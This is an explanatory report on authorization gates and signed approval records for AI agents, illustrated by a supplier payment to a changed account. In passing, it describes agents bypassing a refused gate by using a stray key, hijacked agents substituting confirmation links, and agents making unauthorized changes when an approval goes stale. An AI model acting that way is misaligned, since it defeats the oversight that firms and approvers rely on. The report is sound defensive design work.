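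If nobody answers in time, the gate blocks the payment. The supplier may complain or charge interest, but the firm can recover from a late payment more easily than from a fraudulent one. Sometimes waiting is more dangerous than acting, for instance when an intruder is using an account at 3 a.m. and a security agent requests permission to lock it. The firm should decide beforehand that the agent may lock accounts without approval, since an employee can unlock them in the morning.

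### CIBA: asking on the approver's own device

*Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA) is a standard that lets an application ask a login service to contact a person on that person's own device. IBM describes an arrangement from 2026 that uses it with Auth0, which provides login services, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys:

1. IBM's agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs a person's approval.
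2. If it does, Auth0 sends a CIBA request to the approver through a channel separate from the agent.
3. The approver reads the details and accepts or refuses.
4. For the riskiest actions, the approver must also touch a YubiKey, a small device that holds a secret key.

IBM's example of a request is "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". This is clearer than a question in a chat, but it omits the account number, so it would not have exposed the problem with invoice 7731. CIBA only delivers the request, so other software has to write it. If the agent writes it, the approver is again reading a paraphrase. The gate should write it instead. A phone notification has little room, so it could open the full screen shown above. IBM's description comes from companies that sell these products, and it includes no measurements of how well approvers do with them.

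### CHEQ: confirming an action without the model

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, propose a protocol in which the service that will carry out an action also supplies the details for the person to confirm. Their main example is an agent that books a flight:

1. The agent asks the airline's server to book the flight. The server recognizes that the request comes from an agent and finds a rule that requires confirmation.
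2. The server does not make the booking yet. It returns three web addresses: one for a confirmation server, one for this transaction and one for the eventual result.
3. The user's app opens the confirmation server's page, and the user logs in there.
4. The confirmation server fetches the details from the airline, including the flight number, date and price. The airline has signed them so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
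5. The user accepts or rejects the booking. On acceptance, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the details back to the airline.
6. The airline makes the booking, and the agent collects the outcome from the result address.

The model neither writes the confirmation page nor interprets the user's answer. The draft describes a banking agent that invents an account number and sends money to the wrong account. With CHEQ, the wrong number would appear on the confirmation page, but the user would still have to notice it. In a variant, the agent asks the bank only to "transfer funds", and the user enters the accounts and the amount on the bank's page, so the model never handles the numbers.

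For invoice 7731, the firm's gate should take the airline's role, because the bank could display the account ending in 4471 but cannot know that nobody phoned the supplier.

The three addresses reach the user through the agent, which looks like a weak point because a hijacked agent could substitute the address of an imitation page and steal the user's login. An app could prevent this by opening only confirmation servers that the user has registered. CIBA has less of this problem because the login service contacts the approver's device directly.

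Rosenberg and colleagues published CHEQ as an individual draft, not a standard. The draft expired in April 2026 and left the signature format undecided. *Evidence Challenge* (Schrock, 2026), another individual draft, treats a CHEQ-style exchange as one way to obtain a missing approval. An existing login standard already lets a server require a stronger login. Schrock's draft would let the server specify which signed evidence about the exact action it still needs.

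### Proof of presence and proof of agreement

A fingerprint, face scan or touch on a hardware key can show that the right person was there but not, by itself, what that person agreed to. Tsipursky imagines an employee who verifies her identity and approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The identity check is still valid, but she has not approved the changed order.

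To prove that the approver agreed to an action, their device has to sign the action itself. Tempo's system requires both a tap on the laptop's fingerprint sensor and an approval tied to the specific change or request. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a named approver signs a digest of the action together with the policy that applies, a one-time number and a validity period. IBM says that a tap on a YubiKey gives clear proof that a specific person authorized the action, but this is true only if the key signs the details of the action and not just a login.

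Even then, the key signs whatever the computer sends it. A YubiKey has no screen, so malicious software on the manager's laptop could display one payment and have her sign another. Showing and signing the payment on a separate phone, as in Pollishetty and Cargill's design, makes this harder, because an attacker would have to control the phone as well.

Online shopping needs a looser kind of agreement. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent, as the FIDO Alliance describes it, puts the buyer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase into one tamper-resistant record. The agent can complete the purchase only after a biometric step. If the instruction was "running shoes under €100", the record can show that the purchase matched it, but not that the buyer wanted that particular pair. This may be enough for shoes, since the buyer can return them.

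### How often reviewers catch a mistake

A valid signature on the exact payment doesn't show that the manager noticed that the account had changed. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss a lot and often don't realize it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these mistakes, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 mistakes they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

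In 65 of the 71 cases, they made at least one check beyond the required one, but many checks could not have revealed the mistake. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Similarly, checking the amount on invoice 7731 again would not help, but a phone call could settle the matter.

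Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests choosing an approver who knows the suppliers over one who knows the software.

Attention also appeared to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so it could be a fluke. If it isn't, a fraud scare at the firm might improve its reviews of only the next few payments.

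He and colleagues asked their 248 participants whether they trusted each of the assistant's six plans. Three plans were flawed, including two for financial tasks, and only 3% to 27% of people in each group correctly distrusted them. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at judging them on average. Some of the flaws would have been hard for anyone to spot, though. One plan put two currency trades into a single step, which the assistant's software couldn't handle.

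A travel task is a fairer test, because the assistant often chose an itinerary that visibly didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, reviewing each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, which still left more than three quarters of the trips wrong. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers might then have less reason to look for them.

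Clear wording does not guarantee good decisions either. In Yan's experiment, participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient. Among those who approved every action individually, 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, which nobody had asked it to do. About a third let it buy an airport lounge pass, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Some may have been glad of the call, so those approvals were not necessarily mistakes.

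People who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so knowing about the danger is not enough to make people review actions closely.

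None of this measures how well a finance manager reviews eight payments a day, with three minutes for each and her own firm's money at stake. She may do much better than paid volunteers in a simulation, but a firm should not assume so without testing it.

Dissanayake and colleagues trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators of automated systems struggle to take over when something fails. Later research on *automation bias* found that people may defer to a system's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

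### Blame without control

If reviewers miss this much, a signed approval may do more to assign blame than to prevent mistakes. The agent chose the payment and the firm decided how many requests the manager would get, but her name is on the record. Stronger signatures make this worse because she can less easily dispute that she approved the payment. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful responsibility. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual displays of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability".

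The usual remedies are to give the approver enough time, the relevant information, the authority to refuse, and fewer requests. The evidence for these is uneven. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so this does not show that more time alone would help. Better information made Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate. Pollishetty and Cargill's simulations suggested that fewer requests help mainly if the remaining ones are those that matter.

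The manager's authority to refuse a payment depends more on the firm than on the software. If she has to explain every rejection to her director but never an approval, she will learn to approve. The firm can make refusal easier by accepting that some legitimate payments will go out late and by not counting rejections against her.

The firm can also rely less on her noticing things. For a changed account, the gate could keep the "Approve" button inactive until she records whom she phoned, on which number and when. She could invent the call, but she is much less likely to lie deliberately than to overlook four digits. This requirement also makes it clearer that she is responsible for the call and her decision, and that whoever designed the screen is responsible for what it left out.

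## What an authorization record contains

On Thursday the finance manager phones the supplier, enters the call on the approval screen and approves invoice 7731. The gate now needs a record of her decision that software can compare with the payment and that an auditor can still interpret six months later. A record that covers one exact action is an *action-bound approval*. For this payment it might look like this, with made-up digests:

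```
AUTHORIZATION RECORD, format 1

Action            create_payment: invoice 7731, EUR 12400.00,
                  to account ...4471
Action digest     7c1e-90ab
Principal         the firm
Agent             payments agent, release 14

Decision          approved
Approver          finance manager, key FM-2
Authority         payment rules, version 12: up to EUR 25,000 alone
Rules digest      b3d0-44f7
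Snapshot digest   58ea-c216   (the screen she approved)

For use by        payment gate, live system
Single-use no.    4096-7718
Decided           Thursday 12 March 2026, 14:05
Valid until       Thursday 12 March 2026, 14:20
Conditions        invoice 7731 is unpaid
                  supplier's account on file is ...4471
                  a phone check is on record

Signature         by key FM-2, over everything above
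```

In a real record the account number would appear in full, and the digests and the single-use number would be much longer.

### One payment in one fixed form

The action digest ties the manager's approval to this payment. But a program computes the digest from the exact characters of a text, so two texts that describe the same payment can have different digests. For example, one program might put the amount before the account, while another adds a space after each comma. The gate would then block a payment that nobody had changed.

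The software therefore has to put the action into one fixed written form before it computes the digest. Engineers call this *canonicalization*. For JSON, a common text format for structured data, a published method called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme sorts the fields by name and removes optional spaces. Here is the payment in that form, followed by the same payment to the supplier's old account:

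```
{"account":"...4471","amount":"12400.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"7731","tool":"create_payment"}
made-up digest: 7c1e-90ab

{"account":"...0932","amount":"12400.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"7731","tool":"create_payment"}
made-up digest: e25f-134d
```

Only the account differs, but the two digests look unrelated, so the gate needs no rule about accounts to detect the change.

The scheme can produce different digests for equivalent texts. For example, "12400.00" and "12400.0" are the same amount of money, but their digests differ because the scheme does not change text in quotation marks. The firm has to decide separately that amounts always have two decimal places.

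A text that contains the same field twice is more dangerous. If it gives the account first as 0932 and then as 4471, some programs will use the first value and others the last. The approval screen could show 0932 while the gate pays 4471, and the digests would still match because the text is the same. Schrock's draft on authorization receipts requires software to reject such texts. It also requires software to reject numbers that aren't whole, which is presumably why the amount in its example is in quotation marks.

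A record shared with outsiders doesn't have to reveal the account number. Schrock allows it to contain a digest of the number and some random data instead. Without the random data, someone could try likely account numbers until one produced the same digest.

### Who said yes, and with what authority

An authorization record names the approver, so that a reader can tell whether the approval came from the manager or from the clerk who set the task. It also identifies the rule that lets the manager approve up to €25,000 alone, because the gate has to check that she may approve €12,400. If the firm lowered her limit to €10,000 in April, an auditor who had only the current rules would wrongly conclude that her approval in March exceeded her authority.

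Somebody could edit the policy without changing its version number, but a digest of the policy would expose the edit. Under Schrock's draft, an approval given under one version of the policy does not count under another, even if both have the same name.

The agent's identity lets the gate confirm that the approver did not also propose the payment. If the firm discovers that release 14 misreads invoices, it can also use the identity to find every payment that release proposed. The principal matters when one system serves several organisations. A bookkeeping company might run agents for twenty clients, and one client's approval must not authorise a payment from another client's money.

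Without the evidence snapshot, the manager and the firm could later disagree about whether the screen had marked the account as new. The snapshot can be stored separately, because its digest in the signed record would reveal any change to it.

### What keeps the yes from spreading

If someone copies the manager's approval and presents it again to pay invoice 7731 twice, the signature is still genuine and the digest still matches. The gate can detect the reuse from the approval's single-use number. The bank still needs the idempotency key to recognise a repeated order.

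The validity window keeps a yes from March from releasing a payment in May. A standing grant needs a longer window.

The conditions cover facts outside the tool call. For example, if a clerk pays the invoice by hand at 14:10, the payment is no longer due. The phone call is now a condition too, so the gate checks it even if a summary of the chat leaves it out. The gate can only check conditions that software can test, so the manager would still have to judge a condition like "if the supplier seems trustworthy".

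The "for use by" field is easy to forget. Firms often test payment software on a copy of the live system, where employees approve every request they see. Without this field, an approval from the test system might also work on the live one. Schrock calls the field the *audience* and requires the gate to compare it with the gate's own identifier. Version 10 of the draft mentioned the audience in its summary but left it out of the example record, and version 11 added it.

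Finally, the signature stops anyone with access to the database from inventing an approval. It has to cover the whole record, because if the manager signed only the action digest, somebody could change "valid until" to December and her signature would still verify.

### A signature on one exact action

Several proposals define records like this one. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes human-authorization receipts, which attest that a person approved a specific action, from delegation receipts, which attest that an agent may act for a principal. Schrock's own EMILIA Protocol (EP) authorization receipt covers a single action, while the Delegation Receipt Protocol covers an agent's future actions.

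The EP draft and the Delegation Receipt Protocol are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit these working documents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months at most. Version 12 of the EP draft, dated 16 August 2026, expires in February 2027, and version 10 of the Delegation Receipt Protocol, dated 13 June 2026, expires in December 2026.

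For invoice 7731, an EP approval would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The software writes the proposal in the fixed form, together with the agent's identity, the policy and the time of the request, and computes the action digest.
2. The software prepares a second text for the manager to sign. This contains the action digest, the policy digest, her identity, the audience, a single-use number and the validity window, which lasts 15 minutes in Schrock's example.
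3. Her phone displays the payment using the same data that produced the digest, not a separate description. She confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs. If she refuses, it signs the refusal.
4. The software packs the action, the signed text, the signature and proof of who owns the key into an *authorization bundle*.
5. The gate recomputes the digests and checks the signature against a directory of approvers' keys. It confirms that the right people approved and that none of them proposed the payment. It also compares the policy, audience and time with its own information.
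6. The check ends in "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". An indeterminate result means that the gate could not obtain something it needed, such as whether the manager's key is still valid.

Even "satisfied" only means that the evidence is in order. Schrock has a separate authorization server decide whether to permit the payment. After the payment, the software adds proof that the approval has been used and produces a final receipt as evidence for later audits.

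When two people have to approve, their signed texts must share a number that identifies the attempt. Suppose the manager approves a payment and the director refuses it. On a second attempt, the director approves but the manager refuses. Without the shared number, somebody could combine the two approvals and claim that both had agreed.

Whoever controls the directory could add their own key under the manager's name. Schrock therefore wants the firm, rather than the company that runs the approval service, to sign the directory. If that company runs the directory, somebody at the firm has to attest each new entry. A directory signed only by the service company should count only as that company's claim, but Schrock's reference software does not enforce this yet.

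The proposal has changed quickly since its first version in June. Schrock originally promised to bind "a named, accountable human approver" to one action. Version 12 makes the smaller but more accurate claim that a key in the directory signed the action, and relies on whoever maintains the directory to connect the key with a person.

In July, an independently written checker passed 164 test cases for an earlier version. But the authorization bundle was added later, in version 11, and so far it has one reference checker and 27 test cases, all from the same project. This testing is encouraging for a draft a few months old, but a firm should not treat it as proven software.

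### Signing the limits before the agent starts

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) addresses a different risk. The *operator*, the company that builds or runs an agent, may give it instructions that don't match what the user agreed to, and can change those instructions later. Nelson's delegation receipt is a standing grant that the user signs before the agent does anything.

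To create an authorization record, the operator shows the user its instructions and the proposed limits. The user then signs a receipt containing a list of permitted and forbidden actions, a set of prohibitions that no later instruction can override, a time window, and a digest of the operator's instructions. The signed receipt goes into a ledger, which returns a timestamp and proof of the entry. The agent may not act until that proof arrives. The timestamp service's clock determines the official time, so the agent can't extend its permission by changing its own clock.

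Before each action, the software runs up to 15 checks in a fixed order. It first checks whether the user has revoked the receipt, then checks the signature, the time window and the permitted actions. Later checks compare digests, so if the operator has edited its instructions since the user signed, the software stops the action. When the agent needs to act outside its limits, it can request a *micro-receipt* from the user that covers a single action.

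The draft receipt has no field for an amount, which is a weakness for the payments agent. Each permitted action consists of an operation and a resource, such as "execute" and "payments", so a receipt with that entry would permit a payment of €12,400 to the new account as well as one of €12 to the old account. Nelson bans ordinary language from these entries because software can't tell exactly what "manage email" includes. He also acknowledges that what users permit can still differ from what they mean. For example, someone who permits an agent to write to a calendar may not want it to delete every event. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a separate record with a budget, which would suit small recurring payments better.

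Users often don't know beforehand what permissions an agent will need. Nelson proposes running the agent on fake data first and logging everything it tries to do. The software turns the log into a draft list of permissions, with a plain-language summary and warnings about risky operations, and the user can add or remove entries before signing. This should produce better limits than guessing, although a trial run can't show what the agent would do with inputs the trial didn't include, such as an unfamiliar invoice.

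The draft also offers operators who trust their agent a "guided mode" that runs the trial, approves the limits and completes the receipt automatically. Automatic approval undermines the purpose of the signature. The draft defines no field to show whether anyone reviewed the limits, so an auditor might mistake an automatic approval for a deliberate one.

Some details need more work. The sample code rejects any receipt that the agent has already used in the same session. Taken literally, this would block the agent's second action, though according to the text elsewhere, the check blocks only simultaneous use. The draft starts each session with a trust score of 100. By default, the score falls by 0.8 each time the software detects hidden instructions aimed at the agent, so it would take 88 detections to drop below 30, where stricter treatment begins. A separate risk score could stop individual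 actions sooner. Nelson describes the existing software as an alpha prototype. It passes 1,305 of its own tests, but it only simulates the hardware that is supposed to confirm which model is running.

A firm could combine the two kinds of record. An EP approval has an optional field that refers to the delegation the agent acted under, and Schrock names Nelson's protocol as one possible source. A delegation receipt could cover the agent's routine reading and drafting, while invoice 7731 would still need the manager's signature. EP treats the reference only as a claim, so the gate would have to check the delegation separately.

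### When the agent accepts the terms

An agent that uses another company's service may also have to accept that company's terms. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record of the agent's response to those terms. Suppose the payments agent wants to use an outside service that checks who owns a bank account. The service publishes its terms as separate clauses that software can read. Before its first request, the agent records whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes any of them. It then accepts the terms, rejects them, or accepts them conditionally. If it accepts them conditionally, the service blocks any function that a disputed clause governs.

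For each later request, the agent also records which clause it considered and why it decided the request was allowed. The agent has to go through the clauses again if the service changes its terms or if the agent's model or settings change.

Kadaboina built a system that recorded people's acceptance of terms of service. It could prove who had accepted which version, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen. He argues that an agent can consider every clause, which those users did not do. In his demonstration, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted three prohibitions. It then refused its own request to combine data for behavioural profiling and went ahead with one for statistical analysis.

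But "understood" in such a record is only the agent's claim about itself. Kadaboina notes that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it, and that the same model can answer differently on different runs. The demonstration also used only a handful of clauses that closely matched the requests, so it shows that the record-keeping works but gives little evidence about harder terms.

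It is also unclear whose consent the record documents. In the demonstration, the record names a human principal, but its signature field is empty. Kadaboina points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, an agent can bind its principal to a contract without that person knowing. The firm might therefore be bound by terms that no employee has read. The firm may have legally consented, but the record would show only the agent's decision.

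The payments agent already needs a person's approval to accept new terms. Its notes on each clause could help the approver find the important ones, provided she also sees the original wording. Her signature would then show that somebody at the firm had agreed.

### Two precedents from payments

European banks already tie a customer's approval to the details of a payment. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, covers remote electronic payments. When the bank has to verify the payer, it must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The €400 credit note in the earlier example would invalidate the code, just as it changes the digest of invoice 7731.

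The rule covers fewer details than the record above. EU payment law defines the payee as the intended recipient of the money, so a code tied only to the supplier's name might survive a change of account. For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the payees, so somebody could move €5,000 from one payee to another and the code would still match. A digest of every payment in the batch would reveal a change to either an account or an amount. Article 17 also lets banks skip the usual authentication for dedicated business payment systems that regulators consider at least as secure, so a firm's payments agent may never encounter such a code.

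The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in 2025, uses signed *mandates* for purchases by shopping agents. AP2's documentation describes a checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, and a payment mandate, which authorizes the payment. Each has an open and a closed form. An open checkout mandate records what the user wants and sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, while a closed one covers a single final purchase.

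In AP2, the shop first signs the details of the checkout. The closed checkout mandate then contains a digest of those signed details, so nobody can apply the mandate to a different purchase. Similarly, if the supplier on invoice 7731 signed its bank details with a key the firm already knew, a fraudster with access to the supplier's email could not simply substitute another account.

The European code requires the payer to authenticate a particular payment, with exemptions such as the one for businesses. AP2 is looser, since a closed checkout mandate captures "the user's (or agent's) authorization", according to its documentation. The vendor Eco says that the agent can sign the closed mandate with its own key, and the recipients then check it against the limits in the open mandate that the user signed. For invoice 7731, only the agent would then have signed the new account number.

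### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key on particular data, but not that the manager understood the payment or even saw the right one. Schrock considers a misleading display the most serious risk in his protocol. EP can include a digest of what the phone was supposed to display. With trusted evidence from the signing app, this can reveal a mismatch between the intended display and the payment, but it can't show whether the intended words appeared on the screen or whether she read them.

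The signature also does not prove when she signed. A thief who steals her key in June can sign an approval dated March. Schrock notes that an auditor would need independent evidence of the date, such as an earlier entry in somebody else's ledger.

A signature also does not give the manager rights that the firm lacks. Suppose the agent proposes to send an analytics company a file of customers' names and purchases. Her signature can show that the firm permitted the transfer, but not that the customers agreed to it or that the firm has another legal basis for sharing their data. Neither draft has a field for this, but a firm could add one that points to the customers' consent or to the contract that allows the transfer. The gate could then check that the document exists and has not expired, but a person would still have to judge whether it covers this use.

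## Checking the approval and carrying out the action

The finance manager's signed approval of invoice 7731 is now in the *ledger*, a store where software can add entries but nobody can change old ones unnoticed. The money has not moved yet, because the commit gate must first check the approval against the pending action. Until then the approval authorizes nothing, like the log entry "Alice approved" in *Guarded Commits* before a component checks it.

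### Keeping the key away from the agent

Under *credential confinement*, only the gate holds the key that the bank accepts. An agent that also has the key can bypass the gate, and it might do so even if nobody has hijacked it. For example, if the gate refuses a payment, the agent might find the key in a settings file and call the bank directly to finish its task. The bank would accept the order, and the ledger would contain no approval for it.

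*Guarded Commits* describes three ways to confine a credential, which a firm can combine. Software can create a short-lived token for each approved action and give it only to the gate. The firm can block the agent's computer from reaching the bank, so that every order has to go through the gate. Or it can run the agent's tools in a sandbox that doesn't contain the key, where they can only send requests to the gate. For the payments agent, the network block looks easiest, since software that reads invoices has no other reason to contact the bank. Coding agents are harder to confine. According to the paper, the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run commands that can access the user's own credentials.

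An agent can also gain a new key through an action it was allowed to take. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The price, the order and the delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Their design quarantines whatever the provider returns until software has worked out what it permits. The agent then receives only a reference that works through a controlled service and can't be used elsewhere. In a small staged test, both harmless cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorization. The payments agent could have the same problem when it signs up for a service that checks bank accounts, so the new service's key should go to the gate.

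Even with confinement, *Guarded Commits* assumes that the gate, the ledger and the software that manages the workflow can be trusted. Under that assumption, an attacker who controls the agent can stop payments but can't forge an approval. An attacker who controls the gate can pay anybody, so it makes sense to keep the gate small and to leave language models out of it.

### Faramesh's boundary

*Faramesh* puts the same kind of barrier between an agent and all of its tools. It converts each proposed action to a standard form and evaluates it against the current rules and the recorded state of the system. The result is "permit", "defer" or "deny", and only "permit" lets the action run. If a crash or a missing rule prevents a decision, the action does not run. A person's approval is only one input to this evaluation, so the rules can still block an action that a person has approved.

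A permit contains the action's digest and can also include a time limit and a single-use restriction. The component that carries out actions rejects any request without a matching permit. The paper also suggests creating the credential only after a permit exists and limiting it to that one action, so that there is no credential to steal before the decision.

Faramesh can also run inside the agent's process. This is faster but, according to the paper, assumes that nobody has tampered with the host computer. A payments agent should not use this option, because a hijacked process could skip the check.

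The standard form sorts fields and removes spaces, but it also treats "deploy" and "release" as the same operation. This stops an agent from getting round a rule by choosing a different word, but each such equivalence could cause two different actions to be treated as one. A payment gate should use as few of these equivalences as possible.

In tests that Faramesh's developer ran on a single workstation, a decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, and a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers produced no double execution. These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.93% "coverage" that the same paper reports for normal operation, since it defines anything below 100% as meaning that some actions ran without a valid permit. The paper attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced.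 But by the paper's definition, about one attempt in 1,400 still got through, and a firm would want to know how before connecting a bank account.

### Four conditions for invoice 7731

*Guarded Commits* has a more detailed test. Its gate carries out an action only if four conditions hold.

1. **The path taken went through the required approval.** The developer describes the workflow in advance as a plan with permitted routes, and a validator checks that each route to the payment includes the right kind of approval. The software that runs the workflow then records the steps it actually took, and the model has no part in writing this record. Invoice 7731 took the route for a changed bank account, so it needs the approval that includes a phone check. A yes collected on the route for familiar accounts would not count.
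2. **The rules and the ledger are the ones fixed at the start.** When the workflow starts, the software notes the version of the payment rules and the last entry in the ledger. The manager's approval must refer to both. If somebody changes the rules halfway through so that a clerk can approve €12,400, the change has no effect on this payment.
3. **The gate executes exactly what she approved.** The comparison of digests takes care of this. If the approver is allowed to edit, the record holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go out.
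4. **Any reused or automated decision is itself valid.** The manager decided on invoice 7731 afresh, so there is nothing more to check here. If the gate relied on an earlier approval instead, it would have to confirm that the circumstances match and that the earlier approver's authority is still good. If it relied on a rule, such as one for small invoices, it would have to confirm that the checks named in the rule had passed.

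If any of these fails, the gate blocks the payment. The workflow then needs a corrected plan or a new decision, depending on the failure.

The second condition has a drawback when an action waits for days. Invoice 7731 entered the workflow on Monday, and the manager approved it on Thursday. Read literally, the condition requires the gate to apply Monday's rules, so a stricter rule introduced on Wednesday would not stop the payment. Faramesh uses the current rules and would stop it. Keeping the original version of the rules makes the decision easier to reconstruct later, but it seems safer to require payments to pass both the original and current versions.

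### What the contract tests cover

The researchers tested the first condition on 999 artificial plans with various branches. Some were sound, while others had no approval step, one of the wrong kind, or one that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The plans contained no loops, so a workflow that retries a step first has to be written out as a finite sequence.

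A second test used public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. The software reproduced the digests of all 252,386 stored items. This shows that the store returns what went into it, which an auditor needs, but any working store should pass this test.

Neither test involved a working deployment. No agent tried to get past the gate, no real key was confined, and the public records contained no proof of what their reviewers were entitled to approve. The design also covers only one decision-maker per approval step, so a firm that wants the director's signature on larger payments would have to extend it. Most importantly, the tests did not measure the quality of the decision. The paper acknowledges this and adds that its design offers little to a firm whose software already keeps equivalent records.

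The four conditions also don't require the facts behind the decision to still be true. A clerk could pay invoice 7731 by hand two minutes after the manager approves it, and the path, the rules and the digest would all still match.

### Changes between approval and payment

This gap has already caused problems in products people use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (notices of flaws the vendor has since fixed) for OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, after a user approved running a script, OpenClaw would run it even if someone had rewritten it in the meantime. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. Thirteen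 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in other products.

Agents can't be relied on to notice a change by themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval or a condition changed midway, and told them in the prompt that they could only proceed while both still held. When the agents weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero. In some of the runs without a notice, the agent couldn't have found out, which is a good reason to put the check in the gate.

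The simplest check is to refuse the action whenever anything has changed. Databases often give each record a version number that goes up with every edit, so the gate can save the number at approval and compare it at payment. But most edits are harmless. If a clerk corrects the supplier's postcode, the record gets a new version and the gate blocks a valid payment. The alternative is to list the facts that matter, such as the account number, and retest only those.

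*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches with a test system called ShiftGuard, which covers 16 operations on computing infrastructure and pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In one pair, an agent has read that a copy of some data passed validation and proposes to put it into use. Just before it does, either the validation fails or another program adds an audit note. Both events raise the version number, but only the first makes the action unsafe.

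The researchers ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They also tried five hazards that the lists of facts did not include.

| What the gate checks | Harmless changes it blocked | Unsafe writes under the listed conditions | Unlisted hazards it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the whole system | 100% | None | 2 of 5 |
| Any change to the record | 80% | None | 2 of 5 |
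| Only the listed facts | 0% | None | 5 of 5 |

The 80% figure depends on the design of the test, in which four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record in question. In a firm where people rarely edit supplier records, a version check would block far less. The agent's own changes also sometimes set off the check. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models submitted two approved changes to the same record together. The first change raised the record's version, so the protected system refused the second.

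Retesting facts works well only if the list of facts to retest is complete. One of the missed hazards was an expired approval, which was not on the list for that operation. The authorization record for invoice 7731 has an explicit time limit, so the gate would catch an expired approval. It would miss a supplier added to a blocklist unless somebody had included the blocklist in the facts to retest.

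For payments, a false alarm takes three more minutes of the manager's time, while a missed change could lose the firm €12,400. With only eight payments a day, the firm can refuse a payment on any change to the supplier's bank details and retest the listed facts for everything else. An agent that makes thousands of small edits needs the more selective check, retesting the listed facts. In Zheng and colleagues' busiest test, where most of the background edits were harmless, 77.8% of attempts finished safely when the gate retested facts, 33.5% when it compared the record's version, and 3.5% when it refused on any change at all.

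The version number must come from the software's own log of what it showed the agent. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply the number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed.

The explanation given with a refusal also affects whether a model tries again. In tests where no retry was safe, models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried in 1.6% of cases when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. These were small open models, and stronger ones may do better with a vague message, but it is easy for the gate to return a specific one, such as "invoice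 7731 is already paid".

### Closing the gap between check and effect

Something can change just after even a good check. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a check and a separate write, 45.5% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. The database therefore has to perform the check and the write as one indivisible operation.

Even that can fail if the relevant fact is stored elsewhere. In another test, one program was about to delete an unused file just as a second program was starting to use it. Making the deletion conditional on nobody using the file didn't help when the two operations overlapped, and all 100 trials went wrong. Making both programs take turns by locking the file's record prevented every failure. Similarly, a clerk who pays invoices by hand should have to lock the invoice through the same system the gate uses.

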